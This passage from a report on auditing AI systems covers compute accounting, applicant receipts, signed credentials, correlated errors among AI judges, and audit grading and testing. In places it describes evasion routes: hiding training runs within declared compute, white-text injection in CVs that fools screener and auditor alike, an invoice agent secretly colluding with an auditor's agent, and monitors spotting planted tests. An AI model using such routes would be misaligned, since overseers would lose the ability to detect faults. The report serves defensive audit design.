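10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 operations per second.

Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total comes to about 0.9 × 10^24 operations. Gloria Z compares this with 10^24, the stricter of the training limits in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By this estimate, which she calls rough, an inspector who accounts for 99% of the computing could still miss a forbidden training run.

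Power use gives an independent check, because chips that do secret work still draw electricity. If the 10,000 GPUs and their cooling draw 10 megawatts, the hidden 1% draws about 100 kilowatts, which any meter can register. It is harder to estimate how much the declared work should have drawn, and an error of 3% would be enough to hide the secret work. Network meters help because training and ordinary use produce different traffic patterns. Cankaya's design also requires the host to be able to explain nearly all the data leaving the servers by the work they were doing.

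Inspectors can also test whether a server has room for a secret job by filling its memory with random data and then asking, without warning, for pieces of it. A server that has the data in its own memory can fetch a piece in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while one that has to get it from another machine needs one or two microseconds. A server that passes has no free memory for a hidden model. The test interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it includes the disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timer elsewhere on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

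None of these signals is conclusive alone, but Gloria Z points out that a cheat would have to fake all of them consistently. Repeat visits make cheating harder still. If the owner runs hidden work on one day in ten, and any unannounced visit on such a day would expose it, one visit has a 10% chance of catching it, while 22 visits on random days have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). If the owner knows the dates in advance, as Gujarat's factories did, inspectors may find nothing even in a hundred visits.

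Meters are of little use for the CV system. Its 83 hours of computing are less than 1% of one machine's year, so a second, unmonitored copy would barely change the electricity bill, and a monitor has to count people instead.

### Saying what a record covers

A cheaper measure than any of these devices is to require each record to state its own limits. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades for evidence measure who could have altered a record, and they noticed that a record can earn the top grade while covering only part of the facts. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore attach a declared scope to every record that an audit relies on. It has three fields:

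- whether the observation behind the record ran to completion,
- which population the record came from,
- what the record leaves out, with a reason for each kind of exclusion.

They keep this statement apart from the grade because whether an observation is complete doesn't depend on how well it is protected from tampering. A chip can sign an incomplete observation, for example. If a record does not declare its scope, an auditor may not use it to draw conclusions beyond what was directly observed.

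The verification company whose instrument cut off long web pages also reported that, of 298 pages whose hash changed between two readings, 294 had the same length both times. A monitor that compared only the number of bytes, or the number of records in a log, would have missed nearly every change.

For the CV log, the declaration might state that the observation was completed, that the population was everyone who applied through the employer's website in 2026, and that the log leaves out 4,000 people whom an early filter discarded for lacking a work permit. The monitor would then know to ask how the filter worked. Cruise's 14-second clip would have needed a note that the recording continued after the clip ended, and a police officer reading it could have asked for the rest.

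The provider writes the declaration, so it can lie there too. But a signed statement that nothing is missing gives an authority a definite claim to disprove, whereas the provider can easily explain away an omission as an oversight.

### Facts signed by those who know them

Much of what an AI system needs to know has an authoritative source outside the company. Salfeld-Nebgen works through the example of an AI agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug. The agent may plan as it likes, but it cannot issue the prescription. It first asks for permission and receives a random number that identifies this one request. It then has to collect three signed statements:

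- The patient records system confirms details such as the patient's age.
- A drug-checking service confirms that the medicine does not interact dangerously with others.
- The licensing authority confirms that the prescriber holds a valid licence.

Each signed statement contains the request's number and an expiry time. A separate program checks the signatures and rejects statements that have expired or were made for another request. The agent can carry the statements but cannot forge them. The program refuses permission if any of the three statements is missing, so the system also enforces completeness for this short list of facts.

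In hiring, a university could sign a record of a degree, a licensing body could sign a forklift certificate, and a former employer could sign the dates of a job. The screener could then read the dates directly, which would help the warehouse applicant whose four years of experience disappeared when the parser misread a two-column CV. It would also be riskier for the provider to alter those facts before scoring, because the applicant and the signer would both have copies of the signed records.

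This approach depends on trusting the signers. A university can sign degrees it has sold, a clerk can enter the wrong dates by mistake, and someone who steals the licensing body's key can sign a licence for anyone. A former employer may shorten the record of someone who left after a dispute. Facts can also change after they are signed. A revoked licence still looks valid until the signed statement expires, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends short expiry times, or a fresh check immediately before the action, for facts that can change suddenly.

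This is an improvement because most signers do not care whether the CV system passes its audit, and the provider would have to corrupt several unrelated institutions to cheat with their help. Signing adds delay and administrative work, which Salfeld-Nebgen considers reasonable for high-stakes actions and possibly excessive for routine ones. An employer that gave extra weight to signed facts would also put some applicants at an unfair disadvantage. Large universities could start signing degrees fairly easily, but a small firm that closed years ago cannot sign anything, and a refugee may have no institution left to ask.

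### Applicants' receipts

The most important fact for completeness is that a particular person applied. No institution can sign this fact, but the applicant can hold evidence of it. The employer's application website could give each applicant a signed receipt at upload, with the time, the vacancy and the hash of the file. The website must issue the receipt before any filter runs, so that people whom the filter discards also have evidence that they applied. Ideally a company other than the provider, such as a job board, runs the website and signs the receipts.

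A monitor can then compare receipts with the provider's log, which outsiders countersign so that the provider cannot add entries later without detection. If the early filter discarded 4,000 of 100,000 applicants before logging, a randomly chosen receipt has a 4% chance of having no log entry. Checking 74 random receipts gives the monitor a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry, since 0.96^74 is just under 0.05.

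With more receipts, the monitor can estimate how many people are missing. Suppose it collects 500 and finds entries for 480 of them, or 96%. The log contains 96,000 records, so the true number of applicants is about

96,000 / 0.96 = 100,000,

with a margin of error of roughly 1,800 either way. The receipts also expose CVs that someone altered before scoring, because the hashes no longer match.

People who suspect unfair treatment are more likely to send in their receipts, so the sample may contain too many discarded applicants and the estimate may exaggerate the gap. A monitor can correct for this by having the website contact a random sample of applicants, but then it has to trust the website. If the provider runs the website, it could leave discarded applicants out of the sample or fail to give them receipts. A rule that no rejection is valid without a receipt, like the one browsers apply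 to website certificates, would give applicants a reason to insist on one.

Receipts can also uncover invented applicants if the monitor picks applicants from the log and tries to find them. A random draw from the whole log would contain few of the 272 fictitious women in the earlier example. The provider needed the system to shortlist these women, so the monitor should draw from the shortlisted women instead. The log shows 4,022 shortlisted women, of whom 272, or 6.8%, do not exist. Asking for receipts from 43 of the 4,022, chosen at random, gives a 95% chance of including at least one fictitious applicant.

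Many real applicants will have lost their receipt or ignore the monitor's email, so one unanswered request means little. The monitor can ask shortlisted men the same question. If 30% of the men and 35% of the women don't reply, the difference is a reason to check the women who didn't reply against another source, such as the employer's record of who came to an interview.

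## When the monitor shares the system's weaknesses, and how the safeguards combine

Even when records are complete and truthful, a small team cannot read 100,000 applications a year. Auditors are starting to use AI models to check every record instead of a sample. But the model may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that defeats both a system and its monitor because they share a component.

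### An auditor built on the same model

Suppose the CV screener uses a commercial language model that marks down applicants who took several years off to care for a relative. If an auditor gives the rejected CVs to the same model and asks whether each rejection was fair, the model will probably mark down the career break again and approve the rejection. Applicants can also exploit the shared model. If a line of white text in a CV makes the screener give a high score, the same line may well make the auditor's model approve that score. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a model tends to favour text it would have generated itself, which makes it a poor judge of assessments by its own model family.

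Statisticians measure the overlap with a number r, the correlation between two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes give no clue to the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. If the system and the auditor each miss a share p of all faults, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

If the system and its auditor each miss 10% of cases, both miss the same case 1% of the time when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.44, both miss about 5%, so the auditor catches only half of what the system missed. At r = 1 both miss 10%, and the auditor catches none of the system's misses.

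### Nine judges, two votes

An auditor might try to solve this by asking several models and taking a majority vote. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven companies. On RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44, so the panel was worth

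9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2 independent votes.

Adding more judges of this kind would hardly help, because the formula never rises above 1/r, which is about 2.3.

In Kohli's main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the label chosen most often by 100 people. The value of r was 0.391, which made the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

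Models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than models from the same company, with average correlations of 0.389 and about 0.44. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. None of the tasks was an audit, and newer models may behave differently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the prompt wording or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

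### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The plan depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs.

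The programs were good: six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If their failures were independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). They failed together on 1,255. The mistakes in the code often looked unrelated but affected the same difficult inputs.

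Algirdas Avizienis, the method's leading advocate, and several of his former students blamed casual programming by students and said a stricter process would avoid the problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had claimed only that independence failed for this one program. They also pointed out that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion.

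Voting still cut failures substantially. A group of three programs failed on average on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program, although independent failures would have left only one or two. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected, and voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

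A second reviewer from another company is worth having, but an auditor should not multiply the reviewers' error rates as if their errors were independent.

### The faults that no extra reviewer catches

Safety engineers model this by splitting a reviewer's misses into two parts. With probability g, something the reviewers share makes all of them miss the fault. Otherwise each misses it separately with probability q. The chance that k reviewers all miss it, counting the audited system as one of them, is

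g + (1 − g) × q^k.

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving g. Ghanem and Al-Bander fitted this model to Kohli's panel, assuming that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and estimated g at about 4.6%. Three reviewers would then all miss the same 4.65% of faults, and nine would all miss the same 4.64%, while the system and one fully independent auditor would miss only 1% in common. About 46% of each reviewer's misses would have a common cause. In IEC 61508, an international safety standard, the expected share for electronic safety devices of different designs is 0.5% to 5%.

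Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculation, showed that 4.6% is the highest value the data allow. If some faults are harder than others and there is no shared component, the same correlation gives 3.20% for three reviewers and 0.94% for nine. Data on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish the two explanations, so someone would have to measure panels of three or more.

Monitors can also share a weakness with the system through a component that isn't an AI model. Suppose the CV parser drops half of every two-column CV. One monitor recomputes the selection rates from the log, another reruns 3,000 scores, and a third asks a different company's model to review the rejections. If all three start from the parser's output, all three will approve the warehouse applicant's rejection. A person who opened the original file would see the years the parser dropped. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise note that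 a fixed, hand-written checking program shares no model with an AI system but is affected by every fault in the data feed they both use.

### Grading an audit by its weakest point

The table shows what each score means in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, in which an audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores.

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the system | What the evidence is |
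|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The company's logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud host | Signed logs that outsiders countersign |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and a separate route to the data | Records from sealed hardware, or cryptographic proofs of the computation |

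If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the score for shared components cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the audit's opinion. The top score for evidence assumes that the hardware is sound.

#### Three configurations

To compare different audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander imagine an AI agent that checks invoices against orders and deliveries. Four things can go wrong that the agent does not report. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice names a different payee, an operator rewrites the log, or the agent secretly coordinates with the auditor's agent. The chance that an audit exposes a given fault is

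The chance that an audit exposes a fault is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports what it finds. If the evidence could not reveal the fault, that chance is zero.

They assume that the chance of reporting is 0, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.0 for control scores of 0 to 3. They also assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and that common causes account for 90%, 70%, 46% or 5% of those misses, depending on the score for shared components. The resulting chances of finding a fault are 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%. Finally, they assume that company logs can never reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination.

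| | Internal team, same model, company logs | Outside firm, different models and a fixed program, sealed hardware | Regulator's appointee, different models and a fixed program, company logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (control, sharing, evidence) | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Grade | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions | 5.9% | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| Duplicate invoice | 5.9% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
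| Secret coordination | 0% | 77.3% | 0% |
| Worst case | 0% | 77.3% | 0% |

The internal team's 5.9% is 0.6 × 9.9%, and the outside firm's 77.3% is 0.9 × 85.9%. The firm reaches 90% on duplicate invoices because the fixed program always finds them. The regulator's appointee has the best incentives, but in the model, a company that knows the appointee will read the company's own logs can rewrite them without risk. An appointee who checked the CV system from those logs might notice that it marks down career breaks, but would not notice that an administrator had changed a score.

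All of these percentages follow from the assumed values, and nobody has measured them on a real audit. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied two of the assumptions within plausible limits, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the fixed program helps only with the faults it was written to find, the outside firm's worst case falls from 77.3% to 45.8%. The zeros are also assumptions. In practice an applicant's saved email could expose a rewritten log, so the regulator's appointee would do somewhat better than zero.

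#### Doubts about taking the lowest score

Ghanem and Al-Bander ran all 64 possible combinations of scores through their model and found several problems with taking the lowest score as the grade. An internal team with unrelated models and well-protected evidence (1, 3, 3) gets grade 1, yet its worst case is 51.6%. That is better than the 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on everything, which is their suggested minimum for high-risk systems. Worst cases for grade 1 audits range from 0% to 51.6%, so a reader can learn little about an audit from its grade alone.

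Multiplying the three scores predicted the worst case slightly better than taking the lowest. Averaging them ranked the audits about as well as the lowest score did, but it overrated the audit in 92% of combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest score and 16% for the product. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest score mainly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit. They want auditors to publish all three scores, and they describe their minimum scores for each risk level as placeholders.

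The model is more useful for deciding what to improve first. If an audit scores 1 on everything, raising the score for either the auditor's independence or the difference between the models to 3 leaves the worst case at zero, while raising the score for evidence to 3 lifts it to 17.4%. This ordering depends on the assumption that half the types of fault don't show up in company logs, but it would hold for any audit in which the company can rewrite what the auditor reads.

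#### Two safeguards against one cheat, or one against each

The same reasoning applies to the CV system. Suppose the monitor reruns enough decisions to have a 95% chance of exposing false scores, but cannot find applicants whom an early filter discarded. A second, independent sample of reruns would raise that chance to 99.75%, but the provider could evade both samples by discarding applicants instead of giving them false scores. Checking a few dozen applicants' receipts against the log would help far more than the second sample.

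Once every likely way of cheating has some safeguard, adding a second safeguard against the same kind of cheating becomes worthwhile if it fails for different reasons. A countersigned log and a sealed processor protect records in different ways, but if the provider's staff choose what enters both, one decision can defeat both. Receipts come from applicants, so the provider would need a separate way to defeat them.

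### How deep the audit goes

An independent audit can still be shallow. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade audits of leading AI companies by how much confidence the audits' conclusions deserve.

| Level | Work involved | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months on one system | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic failures of safeguards | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Ready |
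| 2 | Months, with internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties, sabotaged monitoring and tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
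| 4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed heavy investment starting soon, and the costs are rough guesses. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits. For a CV screener, even level 1 would cost far more than the few thousand euros the European Commission once estimated for verifying a high-risk system.

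The levels address an error that Ghanem and Al-Bander's scores do not capture, in which an audit is right about what it examined but wrong about the company. An auditor may test the best-behaved of a company's many models, or a set-up that the company later changes. In the CV example, an audit might find version 4.1 fair at a cut-off of 0.50 while the largest employer uses 0.70. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

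The first three levels give little information about whether the auditors share tools with each other or with the company. Level 4 requires several teams with no shared dependencies. A level 3 audit that used one company's AI model for all its log analysis could cost millions and still miss whatever that model misses. An auditor can report both a level, which describes how much it examined, and the three scores, which describe how far to trust the auditor and the evidence.

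### Testing the monitor

Outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents in 2026, and the company made changes. Ordinary auditors get less scrutiny of this kind. In a review cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that none of the country's six largest accounting firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

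#### Planted faults

The most direct test is to plant faults and count how many the monitor finds. For the CV system, a tester could copy last year's records, lower 200 scores to below the cut-off and give the copy to the auditor without saying which scores changed. If the auditor finds 180, it misses 10% of faults of this type.

Planted faults also allow a tester to measure r, because someone knows for certain where the faults are. Suppose the provider's own quality check also misses 20 of the 200, and 11 faults escape both. Independent errors would let about two escape both. Putting 11/200 into the formula for shared misses gives

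0.055 = 0.01 + r × 0.09, so r = 0.5.

The auditor is then a much weaker independent check than its 90% success rate suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a study that would plant faults in AI agents and vary how many components the auditors share with them. Until someone runs it, the figures for common causes in their model remain guesses.

Testers can plant only the faults they think of, so a tester who doesn't know that two-column CVs can cause errors will not plant that fault. Knight and Leveson describe a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suspect that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. An AI monitor might also recognise an artificial test and examine it more carefully than real records, so planted faults should look like ordinary ones.

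#### False alarms

A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything finds every fault. Suppose 1,000 of the CV system's 100,000 decisions are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. It raises 800 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is correct. Staff who must investigate all 5,750 will probably soon stop checking them carefully.

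A second check can even raise the error rate. Suppose 10,000 decisions have passed the first check and 100 of them are wrong. If the second check misses the same 100 and wrongly holds back 500 good decisions, the share of errors among those released rises from 1% to 1.05%. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model leaves out false alarms, and they acknowledge that this omission will always make more auditing look better.

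They do ask auditors to report both rates wherever someone has measured them. The verification company whose instrument cut off long web pages has published such a test, with 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases. The test also included 60 clean records, and none produced a false alarm, but that result is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. The company tested its own instrument, but it lets outsiders rerun a sample of the checks.

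#### Re-inspection

Planted faults test whether a monitor can find problems, while re-inspection, as in Gujarat, also tests whether the monitor reported them honestly. A second team checking the CV audit should go back to applicants and their original files instead of the provider's log.

The regulator needs to repeat only some audits. In the earlier example of an auditor who could keep a client by passing a bad system, honesty became the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeded 9.6%. Repeating one audit in ten would be enough if every repeat exposed a false pass. If the second team used the same AI tools and exposed only half of the false passes it rechecked, the regulator would have to repeat about one audit in five.

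#### An auditor of auditors

Someone has to organise these tests and act on the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit listed companies in the United States. The government would have final approval over its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. At level 3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted reports and could inspect the audit.

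Such a body could develop the same problems as the auditors. If it relied on fees from them, it would have a reason to overlook bad work, and in a field this small it would probably recruit from the firms it supervises. Its inspectors might also use the same AI models and so miss what the auditors missed. It would therefore need funding and access to evidence that don't depend on the auditors, and outsiders should also be able to test it with planted faults.
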